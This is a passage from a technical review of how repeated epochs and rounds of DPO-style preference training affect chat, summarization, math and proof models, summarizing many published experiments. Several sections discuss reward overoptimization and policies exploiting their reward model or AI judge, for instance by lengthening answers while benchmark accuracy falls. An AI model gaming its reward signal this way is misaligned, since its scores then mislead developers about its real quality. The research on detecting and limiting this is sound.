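| SFT, then one epoch of SFT on UltraFeedback's top responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

GPT-4 judged the answers on both benchmarks, rating them from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench and comparing them with those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The first epoch of DPO hardly changed the AlpacaEval win rate. The three-epoch model scored 4.5 points higher than the one-epoch model, nearly three times the combined standard error. That error covers only the choice of prompts, not variation between training runs. More SFT on the best responses lowered both scores, so the improvement did not come simply from training on better answers.

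Perfect training accuracy does not by itself show that a model has overfit, because a pair counts as correctly ranked as soon as its margin is above zero. If 90% of annotators would prefer the chosen response, the ideal margin is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ requires a log-ratio difference of about 22. A model can therefore rank every pair correctly long before its margins reach their ideal values. This could explain why the later epochs helped, but Tunstall and colleagues did not test it.

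The benefit also depended on how long the team ran SFT before DPO. After more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that response probabilities fall faster during DPO when the model has had more SFT.

GPT-4 both labeled the training data and judged the results. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favor models trained on its own outputs and long answers that may be wrong. Some of the gain from the extra epochs could therefore reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences.

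### Epoch counts in other chat experiments

In *Rainbow PO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) tested training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one to four epochs. The model wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. The pairs were therefore on-policy when training began.

Their method, RainbowPO, changes the DPO loss in three ways. It divides each response's change in log probability by the response's length, blends the reference model with a fixed target margin, and gives more weight to pairs whose text is more predictable under the reference model. They measured results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answer if both answers were equally long.

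| Epochs of RainbowPO | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4% | 39.3% |
| 2 | 50.9% | 47.3% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 47.0% |

Training for three epochs scored highest, but nearly all of the gain came from the second epoch. The length-controlled figures have standard errors of about 0.8 points, too large to distinguish between two, three and four epochs. Zhao and colleagues had also chosen the other settings for three-epoch training, which disadvantages the one-epoch run. In a separate comparison of methods after one epoch, RainbowPO reached 48.1%.

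How much repetition helped also varied by method. SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model, scores a response by its average log probability per token and asks the chosen one to win by a set amount. The next table gives length-controlled win rates from two AI judges:

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo, 1 epoch | GPT-4 Turbo, 3 epochs | Llama-3-70B, 1 epoch | Llama-3-70B, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
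| DPO | 38.0% | 43.7% | 55.5% | 60.1% |
| SimPO | 48.0% | 48.4% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| RainbowPO | 48.1% | 51.7% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

DPO gained about 5 points from two more epochs according to both judges, while SimPO gained almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues do not know why. They adjusted both methods' settings for the three-epoch runs, so some of DPO's gain may come from tuning. A three-epoch DPO run with the same $\beta$ and learning rate but a different warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) scored only 41.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

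In another experiment, extra epochs made no difference. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a short explanation of why the chosen response was better to each pair. Their loss is the DPO loss plus an SFT term that trains the model to write the explanation. They used 12,000 pairs from a dataset called Orca DPO Pairs, without saying who or what labeled them, and a language model wrote the explanations. GPT-4o then compared the trained models with an ordinary DPO model:

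| Epochs | Win rate with general explanations | Win rate with detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 74% | 74% |

The error on each figure is slightly under 3 points, so the later epochs neither helped nor clearly hurt. Just and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the preferences in the first pass, or that it would need better explanations to improve further.

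More passes also cannot teach a model a contrast that the pairs lack. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models to favor responses that expressed particular values, such as traditional or secular ones. The experiments used prompts from PRISM, and a judge based on GPT-4o picked the response that better expressed the target value. They did not use the human labels in the researchers' own Community Alignment dataset.

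When the candidate responses were sampled independently, from either one model or 21, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, according to the same judge, because the candidates expressed values that were too similar. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model for four responses with diverse values, win rates after fine-tuning rose to between 70% and 90%.

### Decline within the first epoch

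In the chat experiments, the researchers examined models after one or more full epochs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), including two of DPO's developers, examined models during the first epoch in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They use "direct alignment algorithms" to mean DPO and similar methods.

The training data were 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with human judgments of which was better. The researchers used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT on the same kind of data, they trained each size for one epoch with three losses (DPO, IPO and the hinge loss from SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$. They also saved intermediate checkpoints, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each checkpoint's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

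For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Most runs with a loose constraint (low $\beta$) did best after about 25% of the epoch, then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of the epoch was only about 180 updates. The learning rate rose for the first 150 updates, so the decline began almost as soon as it stopped rising.

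No pair had appeared twice by then, so repetition could not have caused the decline. The policy had moved too far in a direction that only partly matched the judge's preferences. This is overoptimization, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain because a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, and each run had only a few checkpoints. The overall pattern is more certain because it appeared across losses and model sizes. It also appeared when the researchers varied $\beta$ while training Gemma-2-2B with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's human-labeled HH dialogues.

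### The shape of the curve

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$, to these runs, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Since DPO has no gold reward model, they used win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo for $R$. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself.

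However, a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. This matters for predicting how much of the gain is lost by training too long. If the gain starts at zero and follows $d\,(a - b\,d)$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$ sampling, it peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Under the logarithmic formula, the policy would still have 61% of its peak gain at twice the peak distance. The experiments support a rise and fall with distance, but they do not establish how steep the fall is.

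### Effects of the loss, model size and length

IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC did at the same $\beta$, and its win rates fell less. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it showed little or no overoptimization, as expected from its finite target margin.

IPO's better control did not lead to better answers in Zhao and colleagues' chat experiments, which used labels from a reward model. After one epoch, IPO had a length-controlled win rate of 34.8%, compared with 38.0% for DPO. After three epochs, with settings tuned separately for each loss, the win rates were 39.5% for IPO and 41.9% for DPO. IPO may degrade less over a long run without exceeding the best score that a well-chosen DPO run can reach.

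Model size had a large effect on the summaries. Under the same constraints, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much farther from its reference model than the two larger models did, performed much worse, and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, but they optimized against a separate reward model. In DPO, a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, so it may learn the preferences more accurately.

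The researchers then asked how much of the policy's implied reward came from length alone. For responses sampled from each trained model, they fitted

$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \hat{\gamma}\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the change in the response's log probability since the start of training, $|y|$ is its length, $\hat{\gamma}$ is a fitted constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length does not explain. Length explained much more of the variation for the smallest model than for the larger ones. It also explained more in runs with tighter constraints. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest feature that separates the pairs.

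The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized when it was trained with a version of DPO that penalizes length, so length was not the only problem. The penalty may have made overoptimization worse. At small KL divergences, the standard loss gave better win rates than the penalized one.

### Loss, accuracy and likelihood as guides to quality

For DPO and SLiC, the Rafailov group found little or no correlation between win rate and accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks as labeled. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. The correlation disappeared among IPO models of the same size. The loss was no better at predicting summary quality, and a checkpoint with a lower loss could easily write worse summaries than another checkpoint of the same model.

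Accuracy is measured only on the responses in the dataset, so it cannot reveal a shift of probability toward responses that nobody judged. The researchers demonstrated such a shift with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained it on three example sequences and then on a single preference between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, a large share of the probability went to sequences that were in neither dataset, often to only a few of them. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently. Training on a single preference is an extreme case, but the experiment shows that the effect does not require a language model or noisy labels.

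The probability of the chosen responses was more informative about quality than loss or accuracy was. As chosen responses on held-out prompts became less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement, the win rate first rose and then fell. A developer who stopped training at the first drop in the chosen log probability would therefore have stopped too early in these runs. In the loosely constrained runs, continuing for as long as the margin grew would have been worse.

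### How Zephyr and the summarization results can both hold

The two experiments differ in nearly every setting except the peak learning rate and the size of the largest model:

| | Zephyr | Reddit summaries | Did these experiments test its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | Seven values | Yes, on summaries |
| Peak learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | No, but it was the same |
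| Schedule | Warm-up, then linear decay | Warm-up for 150 updates | No |
| Updates per epoch | About 2,000 | About 720 | No |
| Labels | GPT-4's scores | People's choices | No |
| Responses | Chat answers | Short summaries | No |
| Model | Mistral 7B | Pythia, up to 6.9B | Size only |
| Judge | GPT-4, on chat benchmarks | GPT-4 Turbo, against the dataset's summaries | Only for other chat models |

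The choice of $\beta$ is the explanation with the most direct support, because changing $\beta$ on the same summaries changed how far the policy moved and whether its win rate fell. $\beta$ acts partly by changing the weight on each pair. A log-ratio difference of 20 reduces that weight to 0.12 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 0.45 at $\beta = 0.01$, so at the smaller $\beta$ the pair keeps pushing the policy away from the reference model.

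But a low $\beta$ cannot be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for their DPO chat model, a tenth of Zephyr's, and it still scored better after three epochs than after one. Whether a given distance is too far seems to depend also on the pairs and the model.

**Learning rate and schedule.** The learning rates and schedules make the difference between the Zephyr and summarization results harder to explain. The learning rates of all the updates in Zephyr's three epochs add up to the equivalent of about 3,000 updates at the peak rate, compared with about 105 for the first quarter of the summarization epoch. By this measure, Zephyr's DPO training was nearly 30 times as long, though the comparison is only approximate because the batch sizes and optimizers differed. A decaying learning rate may have made Zephyr's last epoch gentler, but it does not explain why the summarization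 models declined so early.

**Data.** Summaries are much shorter than most chat answers, and DPO adds up log probabilities over tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, reaching a margin of 5 on a pair of 40-token summaries requires changing each token's log probability by 0.625 on average, five times as much as for a pair of 200-token answers. Fitting short pairs could therefore distort the model more at each position. People's choices may also be noisier than GPT-4's scores, which would make large margins less justified. Both ideas are plausible, but neither experiment isolates their effects.

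The largest Pythia model and Mistral 7B have almost the same number of parameters, so size does not explain much of the difference in their results. Mistral was a much stronger pretrained model, which may have helped it generalize from the pairs. Testing that would require training both models on the same data with the same settings.

**Judge.** GPT-4's bias toward long answers could have hidden a decline in Zephyr. The evidence from other chat models is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO still gained from extra epochs when they controlled for length and when they used a second judge. But Just and colleagues trained DPO for one epoch on up to 12,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Zephyr, and found that DPO's advantage over the SFT model shrank as they added pairs. Their judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to prefer helpful, harmless and *concise* responses.

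Just and colleagues attribute the decline partly to UltraFeedback, whose chosen responses are longer on average than its rejected ones. But their DPO model wrote equally long answers after training on the Orca pairs, where the chosen responses are shorter. Labels that favor longer responses therefore cannot fully explain the long answers, and a judge that scores shorter answers higher would penalize the model after training on either dataset.

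The timing of the measurements also matters. Tunstall and colleagues compared models after one, two and three epochs, all at $\beta = 0.1$. They could have missed a peak before the end of the first epoch, although their one-epoch model beat its SFT starting point on MT-Bench. The summarization runs ended after one epoch, so we don't know whether any of them would have recovered. Zephyr may still have been approaching its peak after three epochs, but checking this would require its KL divergence, which the team did not report.

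### Repetition in supervised fine-tuning

One result from supervised training seems to favor many more epochs. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Other models had generated the examples, which had no preference labels. Each run made 51,200 updates, each on one example. The runs ranged from a single pass over 51,200 examples to 128 passes over 400.

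They tested the models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives average accuracy:

| Training | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch on 51,200 examples | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 epochs on 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 epochs on 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 epochs on 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
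| 128 epochs on 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition more than doubled accuracy for all three models. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so the setup did not favor repetition. Loss on held-out examples kept rising as the models memorized the training set, but benchmark accuracy kept improving until memorization was nearly complete.

Kopiczko and colleagues propose stopping when the model's top prediction matches almost every token in the training examples. Olmo3-7B reached that point at 32 epochs, and its accuracy then leveled off. Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at 8 epochs, when it predicted 96% of training tokens correctly, and had fallen by more than half at 128 epochs. The 128-epoch run also used one-sixteenth as many distinct examples as the 8-epoch run, so the decline could come from too much repetition, too little variety or both.

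Much of the benefit seems to have come from learning to finish answers within the length limit. The Olmo models did so 24% of the time after one epoch and about 89% of the time after 32. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, training on examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on examples with right ones, so repetition may have taught these models the form of a long solution more than which conclusions are correct.

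We have good reason to doubt that the result carries over to preference losses. Once a model has memorized an SFT example, we know what it will write for that prompt, but we can't infer this from a low DPO loss. Memorizing an example solution can also be useful in itself, whereas a mistaken preference label pushes the model in the wrong direction on every pass.

The proposed stopping rule does not directly apply to DPO either. The nearest equivalent would be to stop when the model ranks every training pair correctly. Zephyr ranked almost every pair correctly after one epoch but kept improving through the third, while the summarization models got worse before they had seen most of their pairs once.

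Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments are the closest test with a preference loss, and they suggest the opposite. More data helped, but more epochs did not. None of the DPO experiments described here held the number of updates fixed while replacing new pairs with repeated ones.

The best number of SFT epochs may also depend on whether DPO follows. Dozens of epochs might be best for a reasoning model that will get no further training, but for Zephyr, more than one epoch of SFT made long DPO training harmful. A developer who plans to run both stages would need to choose the number of SFT epochs by testing the model after DPO.

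## Experiments that collect new responses between rounds

In most experiments, training the policy on newly labeled responses each round works better than continuing with the old ones, often by a wide margin. The gains usually shrink after two or three rounds, and some runs then get worse, particularly when the labels are noisy or each round builds on the previous round's model.

### Why fixed pairs become stale

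As training changes which responses the policy is likely to produce, a fixed set of pairs provides less information about its current mistakes. A separate reward model also becomes outdated, because it must score text unlike its training data.

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the source of the responses matters in a single epoch of DPO. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using either the dataset's responses, which other models wrote, or new responses from Mistral. PairRM, a reward model, labeled both sets. Mistral's own responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.4% to 25.2%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%, so much of the gain came from longer answers. Using GPT-4's labels instead of PairRM's on the dataset's responses made almost no difference.

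### The choices each round brings

A developer who trains in rounds has to decide what to carry over:

- The next round can use only the newest pairs or add them to the earlier ones.
- If there is a separate reward model, the policy can train against the latest one or a combination of several.
- The policy can continue from its latest version or start again from the SFT model.
- The reference model can stay fixed or give way to the latest policy.

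The last two choices are separate, since training can continue from the latest policy while the KL penalty still measures change from the original. Meta had human annotators label new responses between rounds for its Llama models, but controlled experiments generally get new labels from reward models, AI judges or programs that check answers.

### How drift accumulates when the reference changes

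Suppose each round finds the best policy for the same reward $r$, with a KL penalty measured from the previous round's policy. The solution from the DPO derivation then applies once per round:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) points out that $K$ such rounds lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/K$. For example, four rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.025$.

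The KL divergence from the starting model grows even faster than the number of rounds. If the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, each round raises the average reward by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The divergences are then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_{k-1}) = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{K^2 s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

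With $s = \beta$, the divergence is 0.5 in every round, but the divergence from the starting model is 8 after four rounds and 50 after ten. With a fixed reference, the ideal policy would stay at a divergence of 0.5 however many rounds followed. Adding up the ten rounds' divergences would give only 5, so a developer who replaces the reference needs to keep the original model and measure the divergence from it directly.

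In DPO, replacing the reference also resets every margin to zero. If a pair with a margin of 2 appears again after the reset, its weight in the gradient rises from 0.12 back to 0.5, and at $\beta = 0.1$ training can add another 20 to its log-ratio difference before the margin reaches 2 again.

### Arguments for and against replacing the reference

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to replace the reference model between rounds. The paper constructs a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best response. Training with REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO, makes that response exponentially rare even as the average reward keeps rising, and recovery then takes exponentially many updates. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to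 allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to keep the best response from becoming rare. Replacing the reference allows a penalty in each round that is strong enough to keep good responses from becoming rare, while the policy still approaches the optimum over many rounds.

Huang and colleagues prove this for simplified policies, treating the reward as the true goal. When the reward comes from an imperfect reward model, the same freedom lets the policy overoptimize that model.

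Two methods can also give different results even if they have the same ideal policy in each round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two such methods, one that replaces the reference each round and one that keeps the original reference but divides $\beta$ by the round number. In reinforcement learning against a reward model, the declining $\beta$ worked better than a constant one but not as well as replacing the reference. The suggested explanation is that a recent reference keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable.

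Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* how rounds can become unstable. They analyze IPO when each round's reference blends the latest policy, with weight $\alpha$, and a fixed model. A share $\lambda$ of the compared responses comes from the latest policy, and the rest from a fixed source.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\frac{1}{2} + a$. When the policy mostly writes A, most new comparisons are against A, and C wins them. The policy shifts toward C, which then loses to B, and the cycle continues. In terms of the $\beta$ used here (Chen and colleagues use its inverse), the policy oscillates instead of settling on equal probabilities if

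$$\alpha^2 + \frac{\lambda^2 a^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With 70% preferences, fully on-policy responses and a fixed reference, the policy oscillates only when $\beta$ is below about 0.12. The threshold rises to 0.26 at $\alpha = 0.9$, and at $\alpha = 1$ the policy oscillates at any $\beta$.

When the ranking is consistent and the latest policy fully replaces the reference, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top-ranked response. Keeping some weight on a fixed model prevents complete collapse, but the policy still becomes more concentrated as $\lambda / (\beta(1-\alpha))$ grows.

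Chen and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations based on human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. Increasing $\alpha$, or combining more on-policy sampling with a lower $\beta$, made the policies oscillate more when preferences were cyclic and concentrate more when they were consistent. The policies chose among only four responses, and no language model was trained. They also compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, which can create cycles that an annotator's overall judgments would not contain.

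### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared several ways of carrying data and models between rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters played the part of the human annotator. Each of four rounds had three steps:

1. The latest policy, based on Pythia-410M, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and the simulated annotator labeled them.
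2. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, trained on the labels for five epochs.
3. PPO trained the policy against the small reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

To compare ways of handling data, the researchers restarted the policy from the SFT model in every round. In the first round, the annotator's scores collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at that divergence with every method.

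Fresh responses helped even when the dataset stayed the same size. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 pairs in round four led to a much better policy than the round-one reward model, which also had 1,000 pairs. Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A fixed-size sample from all rounds was only slightly better than the newest pairs alone, so the larger dataset probably explains most of the benefit of pooling.

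Combining reward models was less effective. Averaging their scores or their parameters worked about as well as using the latest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooled data by round four.

Restarting the policy from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in round two, and their average score from the simulated annotator stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Their responses also became less varied. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

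Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. These results measure agreement with a reward model, so they could miss flaws that the simulated annotator shares with the smaller models. Because the policy was so small and the KL penalty so weak, they also provide little evidence about how a larger, more tightly constrained model would respond to continued training.

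### How often to generate new responses

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. *Offline* training never refreshes this model, so every response comes from the starting model. *Online* training refreshes it after every update, and *semi-online* training refreshes it less often. They also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average.

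The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on two kinds of task. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with a reference answer, and each DPO pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. For open-ended chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. AI judges evaluated the trained chat models.

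| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 accuracy | NuminaMath accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
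| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Fresh responses made a large difference on both tasks, but refreshing them after every update had no clear advantage over refreshing them every ten updates. For mathematics, even refreshing every 100 updates worked. Longer intervals also save time, because many responses can be generated in parallel. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly on mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the two chat benchmarks.

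The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts. Each pass over them took 32 updates, so a full run of 1,500 updates made about 47 passes. Online DPO's advantage came from updating the source of the responses without adding new prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best held-out reward, adjusted for length, so the table would not show a decline later in a run.

Keeping the reference model fixed during online DPO on mathematics could make response lengths collapse, and held-out accuracy fell with them. This supports replacing the reference when the labels are trustworthy, although a checker that tests only the final answer cannot penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. The range of likely next tokens also narrowed sharply during online and semi-online mathematics training, and adding a loss term to preserve variety did not reliably prevent this.

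Adding an SFT term to DPO did not help with mathematics, apparently because the chosen responses lost little probability even without it. Sudden divergence was a more common problem. Raising Adam's epsilon, a constant that limits how much the optimizer enlarges very small gradients, made the runs more stable.

Online DPO on chat alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, a drop that the chat scores did not reflect. Training on chat and math together raised accuracy to 57.3% and preserved the gains in chat.

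### Round size, length and weak judges

Shen and colleagues also varied the size of each round while keeping the total number of pairs constant, using PairRM to label the pairs. Training in more, smaller rounds was more stable and produced higher peak scores, though shrinking the rounds further brought little additional benefit. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round, or about 78 updates, which is within the range that worked for mathematics in the semi-online experiments. Each new round refreshed both the responses and the reference model, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

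Answers also grew longer from round to round. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because a model's own responses to a prompt are so alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, chosen and rejected responses had an average similarity of 0.86 in the model's own pairs and 0.64 in UltraFeedback's. A reward model has trouble ranking such similar responses, and DPO then magnifies whatever small difference the reward model picks out. Razin and colleagues also linked similar pairs to likelihood displacement.

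The proposed remedy, AIPO, requires a larger margin when the reference model already assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, and a smaller margin when the reverse is true. It also adds an SFT term. At the same answer length, AIPO scored higher than DPO. SimPO's scores rose quickly over the rounds, but its answers became much longer than those of the other methods, even though its loss averages log probability over the length of a response.

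Growing length is one sign that a policy is exploiting its judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports more serious damage in online DPO when a weak reward model based on DeBERTa supplied the labels, even though the responses were fresh and the reference was fixed. Some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with the SFT model, as judged by that reward model, while their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Gemma-2B's average change was −12.4 points with a standard deviation of 14.1, which suggests that some runs collapsed while others were barely affected.

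### Plateaus after two or three rounds

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested how label errors affect later rounds. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds of one epoch each, using the policy from each round as the reference for the next. The first round used human-labeled HH pairs, and later rounds used the policy's own responses, labeled by the reward model UltraRM-13B. Fu and Xue flipped a share of the labels at random in every round and used GPT-4.1-nano to compare the resulting models with the SFT model.

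| Labels flipped | Win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Without added errors, the model was still improving in round three, though more slowly. With 10% of labels flipped, performance peaked in round two and fell 1.8 points in round three. A drop that small on 1,000 prompts could be chance, but the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts fell further, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

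In the last column, the reference averages the parameters of all the policies so far, with learned weights. This reference depends less on the latest round's mistakes, and it helped even when no labels were flipped. The experiment supports the idea that errors build up through the reference, but it did not include a run that kept the original reference throughout. UltraRM's own mistakes are also likely to follow patterns, unlike the random flips.

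Errors in the labels cannot explain every plateau. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each proof. Lean checked whether every rewrite was valid, and a program measured how far it improved one of three properties: a shorter proof, more independent subproofs (modularity), or fewer explicitly named theorems (dependencies). Each round combined new rewrites with earlier ones and trained for one epoch on DPO plus an SFT term. The table gives the average improvement over the original proofs, using the best of 16 attempts:

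| Goal | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter proof | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| More modularity | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Fewer dependencies | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | Not run |

All three measures peaked in round two or three. Ahuja and colleagues believe the model had by then learned the most common useful rewrites, so it had fewer new ones to learn from in later rounds. Bolder rewrites also failed more often. When the goal was fewer dependencies, the share of theorems with a valid rewrite fell from 75% before training to 46% after round two. The checker guarantees that a proof is correct, but neither it nor the computed measures can show that mathematicians would prefer the new version.

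### Whether a trait grows from one round to the next

A model can also drift in style or attitude while its answers remain usable. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or an effusive, mystical tone, then trained them with DPO for several cycles. In each cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, without anyone judging the pairs. This setup imitates users who always prefer the newest version.

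Both of these traits grew in a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the latest model, which also served as the new reference. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait, and some runs reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and the trait stopped growing there after the second cycle.

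Repeated SFT on a model's own responses rarely had this effect. SFT teaches the next model to copy the last one, which tends to lose some of the trait. Continual DPO also pushes the model away from its original behavior in every cycle, so the changes add up. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in many DPO runs, but the sentences sometimes became very short and repetitive.

Restarting was also the safer choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where a reward model supplied the labels. A restarted model can still learn from earlier rounds by training on their pairs. Real users might stop preferring the newest model once a trait became annoying, so continual training on their choices could level off sooner than it did under a rule that always favored the newest model.

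## What developers report about training released models

Developers who publish their recipes mostly train on their preference pairs only once or twice, and those who want to train further usually collect new responses first. The best measurements come from Olmo 3, whose developers found that the same extra preference data could improve one skill and harm another. These reports are less controlled than the experiments in earlier sections, but they cover larger models, and one describes a failure that reached the public.

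### Weekly rounds of human comparisons

Anthropic described an early program of repeated rounds in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. After building a fixed dataset, Anthropic spent about five weeks giving the crowdworkers newly trained policies, which it replaced roughly every week. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the existing 96,000. In each round, Anthropic mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained a new reward model, and trained a new policy instead of continuing from the last one.

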